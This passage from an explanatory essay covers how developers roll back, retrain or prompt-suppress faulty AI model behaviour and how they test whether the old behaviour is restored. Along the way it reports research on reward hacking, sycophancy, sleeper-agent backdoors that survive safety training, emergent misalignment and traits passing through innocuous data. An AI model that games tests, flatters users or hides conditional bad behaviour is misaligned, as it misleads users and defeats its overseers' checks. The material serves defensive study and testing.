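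A rollback wouldn't have solved the problem either. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.1 also had the goblin habit, and OpenAI thinks it may have started before GPT-5.1. Going back to a version without it might have meant giving up more than six months of improvements.

### If the habit had been harmful

Harmful habits can spread in the same way, and perhaps further. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) recreated the goblin habit in small open models and compared it with other behaviours, including sycophancy and reward hacking (here, writing code that passes the visible tests without solving the problem). They trained each behaviour under one system prompt and then measured it under others.

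When the training prompt described a playful mentor, much like Nerdy, the trained models mentioned goblins mostly under that prompt. Goblin mentions were 61.9 percentage points more common under it than under the other prompts, compared with gaps of 26.0 points for sycophancy and 18.5 for reward hacking. Part of the difference may come from how often the untrained models already did these things, but mentioning goblins was clearly not the behaviour most likely to spread to other prompts.

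Across 120 trained models, habits spread more widely when the training prompt kept the model closer to its default character. In one of the two models tested, the correlation between distance from the default and how well the prompt kept the habit from spreading was 0.72. A harmful habit that a model learned while acting as an ordinary helpful assistant would therefore probably spread further than one it learned while acting as an eccentric character.

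Suppressing a harmful habit with an instruction is riskier than suppressing mentions of goblins, because a few stray goblins do little harm, while a ban that lets through a quarter of dangerous answers about painkillers has failed. Zhao and colleagues trained a model to accept harmful requests. It then accepted all of them, and a system prompt telling it to refuse reduced this to 26.2%, compared with zero before the training. In another experiment, a model learned through rewards to cheat on coding problems. It cheated 53.6% of the time under a prompt that forbade cheating, about as often as under the prompt used in training. Larger models may follow such instructions better, but OpenAI gives no figure for how many mentions of goblins its ban prevented.

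Flattery is harder to detect than the goblins were, because "goblin" is a rare word that a program can count and no such word marks flattery. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *Verbal tics in frontier language models* that counting phrases can't measure sycophancy, because somebody has to compare what the model endorsed with what the situation warranted. Filtering flattery out of the training data would be harder for the same reason, and laboratory experiments have found that traits can pass through generated data that shows no obvious sign of them.

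Some harmful habits would be easier to stop, though. Companies already screen for praise of Hitler, so answers containing it are less likely to remain in the training data through several rounds of training and reuse. Pleasant habits are the most similar to the goblin habit, because people reward them and nobody screens them out. OpenAI could also release GPT-5.5 with the goblin habit because it was harmless. A dangerous habit would have given the company a strong reason to delay the release and retrain the model.

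### Tay's second release

Microsoft launched the chatbot Tay on Twitter on 23 March 2016 to entertain Americans aged 18 to 24. Within a day, users had exploited a weakness to make it post offensive tweets, and Microsoft took it offline. In *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), published on 25 March, Microsoft promised to bring Tay back only when it was confident it could better anticipate such attacks.

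Microsoft's chatbot Tay came back online five days later. It tweeted "You are too fast, please take a rest" several times a second, filling the feeds of more than 200,000 followers, according to Fortune (2016). It also tweeted about smoking drugs in front of the police. The account soon went private, and Microsoft said it had "inadvertently activated" Tay on Twitter during testing (The Star, *Microsoft's artificial intelligence 'chatbot' messes up again on Twitter*, 2016).

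The racist tweets did not return, but that may have been luck, because Microsoft was still working on the weakness that had led to them. The company didn't explain how a test had reached the public. The test system would only have needed permission to post from Tay's real account.

### How to find each route before users do

xAI could have found the retired instructions by comparing the complete text that reached the model before and after the update. To do this, engineers send the same sample requests through the old and new software, save everything the harness passes to the model, and read the differences. The three lines would have appeared as additions that nobody had asked for. The comparison has to accompany every release, including those that are not supposed to affect the prompt. Engineers can also search the code for retired instructions and delete them, so that no later update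 can switch them on.

One question was enough to expose the surname problem, but only with web search switched on. After an incident, testers should therefore give the repaired system the same tools as the public version and ask about its name, its past and the incident itself. They should repeat the questions over the following weeks, because a system that passes on the first day can fail once a meme has spread. They could also test for this weakness before any incident by adding an invented page about the model to its search results and checking whether the model adopts the page's claims.

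When a habit spreads through training data, a developer can measure it under each system prompt and without one, and search the fine-tuning data before training the next model on it. OpenAI searched GPT-5.5's data and found the creature words only after the model had learned from them. If OpenAI had broken down its November counts by personality, it might have suspected the Nerdy one four months sooner.

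Wu and colleagues propose measuring both the share of responses that contain a pattern and the share in which human reviewers judge it unnecessary or inappropriate. The second measure would exclude legitimate mentions of frogs, which OpenAI found to be the majority. It would also suit flattery better than a word count, but it takes much more work. Their review of evidence up to October 2026 found few comparable measurements for the newest models, so outsiders have little evidence of whether a habit has gone.

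Developers could label each training example with the name of the model that wrote it. Then, even if nobody could describe a fault well enough to search for it, they could set aside everything the faulty model had written, much as an operator could set aside labelled notes in user memory.

A company can guard against an accident like Tay's by trying to reach the withdrawn version through every public route and confirming that each attempt fails. Deleting the version would be even safer, but investigators may need it, and a company that deletes old versions too readily may have none left to roll back to. It can instead mark the version as withdrawn and set its release tools to block it unless a second person approves. Test systems should also have no permission to post in public. Microsoft could have tested Tay from a private account with no followers.

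## Experiments on removing a learned behaviour by more training

Reloading an old checkpoint restores the old weights exactly. But the company may have deleted the checkpoint, the old version may be too weak to deploy again, or it may already have the fault, as GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4 had the goblin habit. The company then has to train the behaviour out of the current weights.

To test whether more training can remove a bad behaviour, researchers deliberately give a model one and then try to train it out. They have often stopped the behaviour from appearing on ordinary test questions with surprisingly little training, but have had much less success removing it altogether.

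### Emergent misalignment and its quick repair

In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks whose answers contained security holes. Afterwards the model also gave harmful answers on subjects unrelated to programming, including praise for Nazis and dangerous medical advice. The researchers used the term "emergent misalignment" for cases where training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in general.

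Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect at OpenAI and found that other bad data caused it too. For example, a model trained on wrong advice about car maintenance suggested that a user who needed money quickly rob a bank. The team then took the GPT-4o model that had been trained on insecure code and fine-tuned it on secure code. A second model graded its answers to 44 prompts. After 35 training steps, 0.1% of the answers were misaligned, a single ambiguous case. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) gives the figures as 30 steps and 0%. Each step used four examples, so the retraining took between 120 and 140 examples, about 2% of the number used in the insecure-code training.

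Training on correct health advice, which has nothing to do with code, worked nearly as well, leaving 0.5% of answers misaligned. Wang and colleagues explain the speed of the repair by a pattern in the model's internal activity that responds strongly to quotations from villains. The model probably learned this pattern in pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, when it learns to predict large amounts of text. Training on insecure code made the pattern more active, and training on a few good examples made it less active again. If this explanation is right, the repair may weaken the pattern without erasing it.

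Some of the team's other results fit this interpretation. All the bad behaviours in a wider set became less common, but some were still above their original level after 180 steps. The model repaired with health advice was more likely to write insecure code than the one repaired with secure code. Unrelated data seems to stop the bad behaviour from spreading to other subjects but leave more of the original fault in place.

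### Prompts unlike the repair data

In Betley's experiment, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on ordinary questions and 65% of the time when the prompt resembled a coding task. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested whether such a difference remains after further training meant to remove the misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on the insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless conversation. They repeated this with three random starting points and collected 100 answers to each of eight open questions from each resulting model.

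After further training on 10,000 examples, almost no answers to the plain questions were misaligned. When a system prompt asked for the answer inside a Python template, the rate was about ten times as high, at 0.41% (roughly ten answers in 2,400). The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers. The further training had removed nearly all the bad behaviour even under the coding prompt, but a company that asked only the plain questions would have missed what remained.

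The gap was much wider when the team mixed good and bad examples in one dataset, as might happen if a developer retrained a model on partly cleaned data. When 20% of the mixture was insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time on the plain questions and 22.3% of the time under the coding prompt. In another version, the bad examples were fish recipes with poisonous ingredients. The resulting model gave no misaligned answers to a user bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers to a user bored on a fishing trip were misaligned.

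Dubiński and colleagues also describe a more realistic experiment, which MacDiarmid and colleagues ran at Anthropic. The models in that experiment had learned to cheat during reinforcement learning (training by reward) and had become misaligned more broadly. Safety training on chat-style prompts eliminated the misalignment in chat-style tests, but up to 70% of it remained in some tests where the model worked as an agent.

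Repair data can easily leave out the situation in which the behaviour survives. Suppose the painkiller chatbot learned its dangerous answers from badly written pharmacy records. Training on ordinary conversations might correct what it tells the public, but a hospital that pastes similar records into its prompts could still get the old answers. Testers would only think to try this if they knew what the bad data looked like, so the company should keep a copy after removing it from the training set.

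Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (2024) had earlier shown that safety training can fail to remove a conditional behaviour. Hubinger and colleagues trained models to behave badly only when a particular cue appeared in the prompt. The behaviour survived all the standard methods they tried, and persisted most in the largest models. One method was adversarial training, in which developers provoke the bad behaviour and then train against it. This training could teach a model to recognise its cue more precisely, which made the behaviour harder to find.

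Those researchers deliberately built in the condition, so their work leaves open whether a real model would ever acquire one. The insecure-code results suggest that one could, since nobody intended the link between coding prompts and bad answers. But this accidental condition was far easier to train away than the deliberate one.

### Whether a repair lasts

A company that repairs a model will usually keep training it, and later training can undo the repair. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-14B, an open model, on repeated cycles of bad and then good financial advice. They used LoRA, which saves computation by training a small set of added weights and leaving the original ones unchanged. At first the repair looked fast and permanent, because 40 examples of good advice were enough and a second round of bad advice had little effect.

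Then they noticed that the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When they made the lengths similar, the second round of bad advice made the model misaligned again. According to the paper's abstract, the rapid repair also largely disappeared, but in the detailed results the model still recovers soon after the good examples begin. The apparent resistance to a second round was certainly misleading. Other experiments could have the same problem if their good and bad examples differ in style as well as content.

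*Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that a model adapts faster to data like that in an earlier stage of training, even after intervening training has reversed its behaviour. The model returns to its earlier behaviour faster if the first stage was longer. In models repaired after emergent misalignment, a few steps of harmful training fully restored the bad behaviour.

Safety training does not simply reverse harmful training. *The Art of (Mis)alignment* (2026) alternated the two for five rounds on Llama 3.1. One widely used set of safety data lowered the model's score for unsafe answers only from 0.74 to 0.63 in the first round, and had little effect later. The best repair data was the dataset that had caused the harm, with its preferred and rejected answers swapped. Even that did not return the model to its original state, and the model's usefulness declined modestly over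 the five rounds.

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, offer a general theory of why such training is fragile. They compare a model to two springs joined end to end, one for each dataset it has learned from. A pull on the pair stretches the weaker spring more. In their idealised mathematics, later training worsens the model's fit to each earlier dataset in inverse proportion to its size:

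**size of dataset 1 × loss of fit to dataset 1 ≈ size of dataset 2 × loss of fit to dataset 2**

If pretraining used 10,000 times as much data as a repair, further training would damage the repair roughly 10,000 times as much as it damaged what the model learned in pretraining, so the model would drift back towards its pretraining behaviour.

Researchers fine-tuned Llama2-7B and Gemma-2B on 1,000 to 10,000 safe examples and then on up to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models trained on more safe examples started out safer, but their safety declined faster during the unsafe training before levelling off. This faster decline was more pronounced in larger models (the range tested was 0.5 to 7 billion weights) and in models with more pretraining. A company therefore can't assume that more repair training will make the repair last longer.

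A model doesn't drift this way while only answering questions, because its weights stay the same. Ji and colleagues had to train their models on opposing data, which a company would not normally do on purpose. A harmless later update is more relevant to companies. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026) tested one on models that had been repaired by teaching them to resist cues in a prompt that might sway their answers. After 125 steps of ordinary instruction training, the repaired Gemma models had lost between 19% and 45% of their improvement. But the same training also made the unrepaired model easier to sway, and once the researchers subtracted that change, the remaining loss was too small to distinguish from chance. On cues that the repair had not covered, some repaired models did worsen more than the unrepaired model. Harmless updates therefore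 seem less likely to undo a repair than more training on bad data, but a company still has to repeat its tests after each update.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Such exposure can come from data that looks harmless. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) gave a "teacher" model a trait, such as a preference for owls. They had the teacher generate sequences of numbers and discarded any output that contained anything else. They then took a fresh copy of the model the teacher was made from, called the "student", and fine-tuned it on the numbers. The student's preference for owls rose substantially, though the word never appeared in the fine-tuning data.

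Misalignment spread in the same way, even after the researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. It also spread through written reasoning about mathematics problems, even though the researchers had kept only correct and harmless examples. Neither the researchers nor the language models they used as detectors could reliably find signs of the traits in the data.

The effect mostly disappeared when the teacher and student came from different base models, which are the models developers turn into finished versions. Numbers written by a version of GPT-4.1 nano affected another copy of GPT-4.1 nano but not Qwen2.5. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did affect each other, probably because OpenAI had trained both from the same checkpoint.

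Cloud and colleagues prove a theorem that helps explain this. Let *d* be the small change in weights that turned the shared starting model into the teacher, and let *J* describe how the model's output on some input responds to small changes in its weights. The student takes one small training step to bring its output closer to the teacher's. If squared error measures the difference between the outputs, then to a close approximation:

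**movement of the student in the direction of *d* ∝ ‖*Jd*‖²**

The right-hand side is a squared length, so it can't be negative. This means the step can't move the student away from the teacher along that direction, whether the input concerns owls or numbers. If the student starts from different weights, *d* no longer describes the difference between the two models, and the guarantee fails. The theorem covers one small step, so it doesn't establish how much of a trait remains after thousands of larger ones.

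Researchers dispute how often this happens in practice. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect in small open models depended on LoRA and vanished when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the prompt. One Qwen student named wolves in 50.4% of its answers with the same system prompt as in training, but in 12.9% with no system prompt, not far above the original model's 8.9%.

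However, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond Owls* that more complicated behaviour can also pass from teacher to student. Their teacher answered in French whenever a prompt contained a female name. A student trained on the teacher's number sequences answered in French for 23.5% of female names and no male names. In another experiment, a teacher cheated at computer chess, and its students cheated in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the untrained model.

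The chess students learned from the teacher's probabilities for each possible next token (a word or part of one), which carry more information than the finished text. A company reusing saved answers would normally have only the text. But text alone was enough in a third experiment, where training on 11,000 answers to unrelated requests, written by a teacher skilled at counting letters, raised the student's letter-counting accuracy from 27.3% to 59.8%. The team trained every student with LoRA, so the objection that the effect may vanish in full training remains unanswered.

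This matters after a rollback because the restored checkpoint and the withdrawn version often share a base model. Suppose a company withdraws a flattering chatbot after four days, deletes every flattering answer it wrote, and trains the restored version on the rest. Even if the remaining answers are about tax forms and train times, they might still push the model towards flattery. Filtering by content may not prevent this, but if the company has labelled its training examples with the model that wrote them, as suggested earlier, it can remove everything the faulty version wrote.

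This precaution would lose some good training data, but it is worth taking if the next model will start from the same base. A model with a different base probably can't be affected through this hidden route, though it could still imitate visible habits, as may have happened with the goblins. Another company that trained on the chatbot's answers would face the same two possibilities, and it might never learn that the chatbot had been faulty.

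### From laboratory models to deployed ones

Most of these experiments used short fine-tuning runs on open models much smaller than those behind the leading chatbots. The results also depend on the training method. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes work by Drake and Eberstadt in which LoRA training on insecure code brought out a villainous pattern in a 32-billion-weight model, while full training on the same data did not. A repair that weakens this pattern might therefore do little for a model that became misaligned in another way.

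The faults were also unusually easy to work with. Wang and colleagues point out that they already knew what the bad behaviour was, another model could easily recognise it, and it came from brief, narrow training. They don't claim that light fine-tuning would remove other kinds of misalignment. GPT-4o's flattery was harder on all three counts, since it came from a large update with many changes and OpenAI had no test for it.

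Some of the artificial conditions probably make removal look harder than it is. Hubinger's team set out to create a behaviour that would be hard to remove, and few developers would use training data that was one-fifth insecure code. According to Nature Asia, the subliminal-learning researchers acknowledge that traits such as a favourite animal are simplistic.

Larger models may be harder to repair, because the problem grew with model size in both the *Sleeper Agents* experiments and Ji's. But the largest model in Ji's comparison had only 7 billion weights, which is too few to support a forecast for the biggest commercial models.

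### Reloading, retraining and suppressing by prompt

The third remedy, after reloading and retraining, is to forbid the behaviour in the system prompt without changing the weights. This is the quickest of the three, but in the experiment by Zhao and colleagues, a model trained to accept harmful requests still accepted about a quarter of them under such a prompt.

The wording of a prompt can also trigger the behaviour. In the *Conditional misalignment* experiments, Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code under a system prompt telling it to be malicious. This technique, called inoculation prompting, is meant to tie the bad behaviour to the prompt, so that removing the prompt removes the behaviour. But several harmless prompts brought it back, and one of the most effective was nearly identical to Grok's retired instructions not to be afraid to offend and to reflect the tone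 of a post. That prompt did not make the original GPT-4.1 misaligned, which fits the earlier suggestion that Grok's prompt and its training may both have contributed.

Even a prompt that forbids a behaviour can trigger it. The team trained other copies of GPT-4.1 on answers that matched Hitler's biography, under a prompt to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. When the team later used the prompt "Never adopt any unexpected characters", some of these models called themselves Hitler at substantial rates. The results varied widely between copies, so a company would have to test such a ban on the exact model that will receive it.

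Developers with access to a model's internal activity can try steering, which means adjusting that activity while the model answers. Like a prompt, steering works only while it is applied. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, steered single features and brought misaligned open models back to nearly their original rates of misalignment. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reported less success with Llama-3.3-70B, where two methods reduced misaligned answers from 40.7% to 24.2% and 20.8%.

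| | Reloading an unaffected checkpoint | Retraining the faulty weights | Suppressing by prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What it removes** | Everything the update did to the weights | Most of the behaviour on prompts like the repair data | Nothing from the weights, though the behaviour may become rarer |
| **What it leaves** | Older faults, saved memories and training data written by the faulty version | Possible bad behaviour on unusual prompts, and a risk of quick relapse | The whole fault, for any request sent without the prompt |
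| **What it costs** | The update's improvements, plus storage and up to a day or so to switch | A training run, wide testing and perhaps some usefulness | Minutes to write, extra text in every request, and tests for accidental triggers |

Of the three methods, only reloading an earlier checkpoint removes the fault from the weights without requiring anyone to understand it. A developer can lose fewer improvements by saving checkpoints during an update as well as before it. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), models trained on insecure code for 40 steps became misaligned, but those stopped at step 8 had already learned the coding task and remained aligned. A large update might have no such stopping point, but a developer can look for one only if it has kept the intermediate checkpoints.

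A company can also combine these remedies by limiting the harm with a prompt, reloading the old checkpoint, and then repeating the update from that checkpoint without the data or reward that caused the fault. This takes longer than repairing the faulty weights with a few hundred good examples, but the new version won't have learned the bad behaviour if the company has found the real cause. If every available checkpoint has the fault, the company has to retrain the faulty weights or start again from pretraining, which is far more expensive.

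## How to measure whether the old behaviour has been restored

In April 2024 some users complained that Anthropic's Claude 3 had got worse since its launch. Jason Clinton, who worked at Anthropic, replied that tens of thousands of servers all loaded the same unchanging model file and ran the same software, so he saw no way for the model's behaviour to drift (quoted in Willison, 2024).

His argument depends on the software as well as the file. Sixteen months later, faults in the systems that ran several Claude models made their answers worse. A company that rolls back a model and confirms that every server holds the right checkpoint has therefore ruled out only one possible cause of worse answers.

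### Three faults at Anthropic, August and September 2025

By 2025 Anthropic was running Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs. It sold access directly and through the cloud platforms Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud's Vertex AI. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults that overlapped that summer and attributes them all to infrastructure.

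| Fault | What it affected | When the repair finished |
|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests from 5 August, rising to 16% in the worst hour of 31 August | 16 September on Anthropic's own platform and Vertex AI, 18 September on Bedrock |
| Stray characters in answers | Opus 4 and 4.1 on 25–28 August, Sonnet 4 from 25 August to 2 September | 2 September |
| Errors in choosing the next token | Haiku 3.5, and probably some Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 requests, from late August | 4 September for Haiku 3.5, 12 September for Opus 3 |

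The routing fault sent ordinary requests to servers set up for very long texts. It stayed small until 29 August, when a routine change to how Anthropic distributed traffic made it much worse. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code during the fault had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Some were affected much more than others, because a conversation that reached a wrong server tended to stay there. On Bedrock the fault never affected more than 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests, and on Vertex AI it affected fewer than 0.0004%.

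A bad setting on the TPU servers occasionally put Thai or Chinese words into English answers. Anthropic rolled the setting back.

The token fault came from the fast approximate method Anthropic used to find the most likely candidates for each token. This method sometimes returned completely wrong results. In December 2024, engineers noticed that the most likely token occasionally disappeared, and they added a workaround. In August 2025, they fixed what they believed was the cause and removed the workaround, which had been hiding the deeper fault. Whether an error appeared could depend on which operations had run just before or whether debugging tools were on, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

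Anthropic announced the repairs before they were complete. In its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), it described the routing fault as resolved on 9 September, but according to the postmortem, that repair finished on Anthropic's own platform a week later. Anthropic also described the token fault as resolved, then added three days later that it had affected Opus 3 too. It closed the incident on 17 September, while the routing repair was still rolling out to Bedrock.

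### Why the evaluations missed them

Anthropic says that its evaluations didn't capture what users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, and that it relied too much on noisy evaluations. Noise could easily hide the routing fault in its early weeks. Suppose a model normally gets 80% of 1,000 benchmark questions right. If 0.8% of the questions go to the wrong servers and the model fails every one of them, its score drops by 0.64 percentage points. Chance alone typically moves the score by about 1.3 points.

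Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read, so they had trouble finding examples to reproduce. The symptoms also differed between platforms, so the complaints seemed to contradict one another.

Anthropic has since developed evaluations that better distinguish a working system from a broken one, and said it would run evaluations continuously on the systems that serve the public. The software engineer Mike Hearn, quoted in InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), thought the company relied too heavily on evaluations and was struck by an apparent lack of unit tests, which check one small component directly. His criticism is reasonable for the token fault, because a program can compare the approximate method's choice with the exact method's without judging quality. But the fault appeared only with certain model configurations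 and numbers of simultaneous requests, so the unit test would have had to cover those too.

A model's outputs can also differ on another company's servers, even when the weights are nominally identical. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) examined 31 commercial services offering Meta's open Llama models in summer 2024. The outputs of 11 differed detectably from those of Meta's released weights. Providers sometimes store the weights at lower precision to save money, or fine-tune them, without telling customers.

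### Alarms that harmful answers don't set off

Some hosting services can roll back a bad release automatically. On Amazon's SageMaker AI, the operator sets alarms on chosen measurements. If an alarm goes off during a set monitoring period, the service returns all traffic to the old version. AWS's *Auto-Rollback Configuration and Monitoring* warns that the feature does nothing without alarms. The alarms in its examples track the rate of failed requests and the time the model takes to respond.

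A fluent but dangerous answer about painkillers sets off neither alarm, so the monitoring period ends and the release counts as a success.

SageMaker also accepts measurements that operators define themselves, so an operator could have a classifier read the answers and set an alarm on the number it flags. However, false positives can hide a real fault. Suppose the classifier flags every harmful answer but also 1% of harmless ones. A bad update goes to 5% of the hypothetical service's traffic, or 50,000 answers an hour, and makes 0.1% of those answers harmful. The flags rise from about 500 an hour to 550. Chance alone typically moves the hourly count by about 22, so a cautious operator might set the alarm at 567, which would miss the fault in about three hours out of four. Over ten hours, though, the update adds 500 flags, while chance typically moves the total by only about 71. An alarm for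 harmful answers therefore needs a longer window than one for crashes, and the monitoring period has to be at least as long as that window.

### Running a restoration test

A restoration test compares the system's behaviour after a rollback with a record of its behaviour before the update. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) presents a method for measuring whether an update has changed a model's tendencies. Much of the method can be adapted to test restoration. Kaplan fine-tuned two small open models on varying mixtures of good and subtly harmful medical advice, then tried the method on them.

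Before the release, the team runs a fixed set of prompts on the version in service and saves the answers, along with everything that could affect them, such as the system prompt, reasoning effort, randomness setting, tools and retrieved documents. It should also save the name of the model that answered. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that, in Anthropic's own apps, a filter passed some prompts meant for the Claude Fable 5 model to the weaker Opus 4.8. Claude Code recorded the switch only in a separate log entry, so a tester could have scored the wrong model without noticing.

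The team then runs the whole set again on the same version. Any difference between the two runs is noise, and the restored system can't be expected to match the record more closely than this second run did. In Kaplan's main set of questions, two runs of an unchanged model typically differed by about three percentage points.

If the update is faulty, the team should put the same prompts to the faulty version before withdrawing it, along with new prompts based on the complaints. A test that can't distinguish the faulty version from the old one will pass the restored system whether or not the fault is gone. For this reason, the evaluations that missed GPT-4o's flattery and the Claude Code faults would have been useless as restoration tests. Nobody will have recorded the old version's answers to the new prompts, but the company can still get them if it has kept a working copy of the entire old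 system, including its system prompt, filters and settings. Without such a copy, it can only compare the restored system's rate of bad answers with a limit fixed in advance.

After the rollback, the team sends all the prompts through the same public routes that customers use, on every kind of chip and every cloud platform. It also needs to test every reasoning setting. One of Kaplan's models, trained on data in which 75% of the medical answers were harmful, gave harmful advice on 2% of new medical questions when it reasoned before answering and on 42% when he switched reasoning off. A company that tested only the default setting would have passed this model. Kaplan's models were small, and the gap between settings may be smaller in larger ones.

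The test should also include real user memory, used with the users' permission and still containing the notes the faulty version wrote. If the chatbot flatters people when it has those notes and stops when the team removes them, the rollback has restored the model but left the fault in memory.

One grader should then score the old and new answers, shuffled together and without labels. If the grader is slightly too lenient, this has little effect on the comparison as long as it is equally lenient to both versions. Reusing last month's scores makes equal leniency less certain, because the grader is usually an AI model that may have changed since then. Empty replies and error messages should be counted separately, since they are neither harmful nor evidence of good behaviour.

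Finally, the team compares the rates separately for each platform and each kind of behaviour. Suppose 3% of answers to a set of sensitive prompts were harmful before the update. After the rollback, the rate is 3% again everywhere except on one platform with 5% of the traffic, where it is 20%. The combined rate is 3.85%, which looks like near-complete restoration. Averaging over behaviours can hide a change in the same way. In a preliminary run by Kaplan, harmful training shifted two of seven tendencies most clearly, but the overall score didn't move.

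### How many answers the test needs

The simplest case is a behaviour that should almost never occur. If a fraction *p* of answers is harmful, the chance of seeing *n* harmless answers in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest rate that a clean run leaves plausible:

**(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n**

Ruling out a harmful rate of 0.1% takes about 3,000 answers with no harmful ones. Getting no harmful answers in 300 rules out only rates above 1%, so a system giving a million answers an hour could still produce nearly 10,000 harmful ones in that time. But even a system with a true rate of 0.05%, half the limit, would fail the 3,000-answer test about 78% of the time by giving at least one harmful answer. A company that expects occasional failures needs a larger test that allows a few harmful answers.

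Other behaviours have a rate above zero even in a good version. To tell two rates *p₁* and *p₂* apart, the usual approximation is:

**answers per version ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²**

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, counting errors in both directions, and the 0.84 sets the chance of detecting a real difference (the test's power) at 80%. For rates of 6% and 3%, the formula gives a sample size of about 750 answers from each version.

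That is enough to show that the faulty version was worse than the old one, but not that the restored version is as good, because a test that is too small can miss a real difference. If the restored version's true rate were 5% instead of the original 3%, a test with 750 answers per version would miss the difference about half the time.

A restoration test should instead start from the assumption that the restored version is still worse by at least some margin, and make the data disprove it. The company has to choose the margin before seeing the results. When the true rates are equal, the number needed is:

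**answers per version ≈ (1.645 + 0.84)² × 2p(1 − p) ÷ margin²**

With a 3% rate and a margin of one percentage point, this comes to about 3,600 answers per version. The calculation uses 1.645 instead of 1.96 because the test is one-sided, checking only that the restored rate is no more than one point above the old one. Checking that it is also no more than one point below takes about 5,000 answers per version. This stricter test is useful if a lower rate could also signal a problem, such as the chatbot having begun to refuse everything.

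| What the company wants to establish | Answers needed |
|---|---|
| Harmful rate is below 0.1% | 3,000 from the restored version, none harmful |
| 6% differs from 3% | 750 per version |
| 0.9% differs from 0.4% | About 4,000 per version |
| Restored rate is at most one point above 3% | 3,600 per version |
| Restored rate is within one point of 3% either way | 5,000 per version |

Halving the margin to half a point would raise the number of answers needed from 3,600 to 14,400. All these figures assume that the answers are independent, which they are not if a team asks the same few questions many times or in different words. Kaplan used six wordings of each question and found that the overlap between them multiplied the variance by up to three, so a test that would need 3,600 independent answers could need up to 10,800. He found that most of the noise came from the models' own randomness,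 and that writing more questions improved precision more than using a better grader. Asking both versions the same questions and comparing their answers question by question also reduces the noise.

Testing every platform further increases the number of answers needed. Three kinds of chip, with reasoning on and off and with memory on and off, make 12 combinations. If each test has 80% power, a perfectly restored system has a one-in-five chance of failing each one, so it would pass all 12 only about 7% of the time. To give it an 80% chance of passing them all, the company needs about 8,100 answers per combination, or roughly 97,000 in total, and a baseline of the same size. A large service that gives a million answers an hour produces 97,000 in about six minutes, but a small operator may have to test only its busiest combinations.

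This testing shouldn't delay a rollback. The company can restore the old version immediately, check a few hundred answers for a major failure, and finish the full test over the following days. It shouldn't announce that the old behaviour is back until the full test is finished.

### What an outside operator can check

An operator who builds on another company's model can't inspect the checkpoint but can test whether the model behind an API has changed. Gao and colleagues' method compares whole samples of text and needs only about ten answers per prompt. It detected a range of alterations with a median power of 77.4%.

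In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) describe a check that costs a thousandth as much as earlier methods. Some APIs return the probability the model gave to each token. The researchers repeatedly requested a single token and averaged these values, which let them detect a change as small as one step of fine-tuning.

Such a check could quickly warn an operator that the provider's announced rollback hasn't restored the old model, but it is less useful for confirming that behaviour is back to normal. The test in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) assumes the weights are unchanged until the data show otherwise, whereas a restoration test needs to start from the opposite assumption. A very sensitive check may also raise an alarm when the provider has only moved the same weights to a different chip. *API-TAIL* (2026) tries to avoid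 this by calibrating its test across the legitimate ways of running a model. Even then, the operator learns only that something has changed, and has to run its own prompts to find out whether the change matters.

### Rare triggers and long conversations

A model can pass a restoration test even if it still behaves badly in unusual circumstances. If one prompt in 10,000 triggers the bad behaviour, a random sample of 3,600 prompts has only a 30% chance of including at least one. A service that answers a million prompts an hour would receive about 100 such prompts every hour. Prompts built from the original complaints, or from the bad training data if the company has kept it, are more likely to trigger the behaviour than additional random prompts.

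Kaplan's test uses single questions, as most evaluations do, so it can't find faults that develop over a conversation. He cites a study in which Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same API name. In long conversations, the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour had reversed by the second test.

Long conversations are hard to repeat because the user's later messages responded to what the old version had said. The team can keep a saved conversation fixed and have the restored version write only the last reply, but that won't show whether flattery builds up over 20 turns. It can also have another model play the user, but that model may not behave like a real user. Either way, the replies in a conversation depend on one another, so each conversation counts as one trial whatever its length, and the team needs 3,600 conversations instead of 3,600 answers.

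### Models that recognise a test

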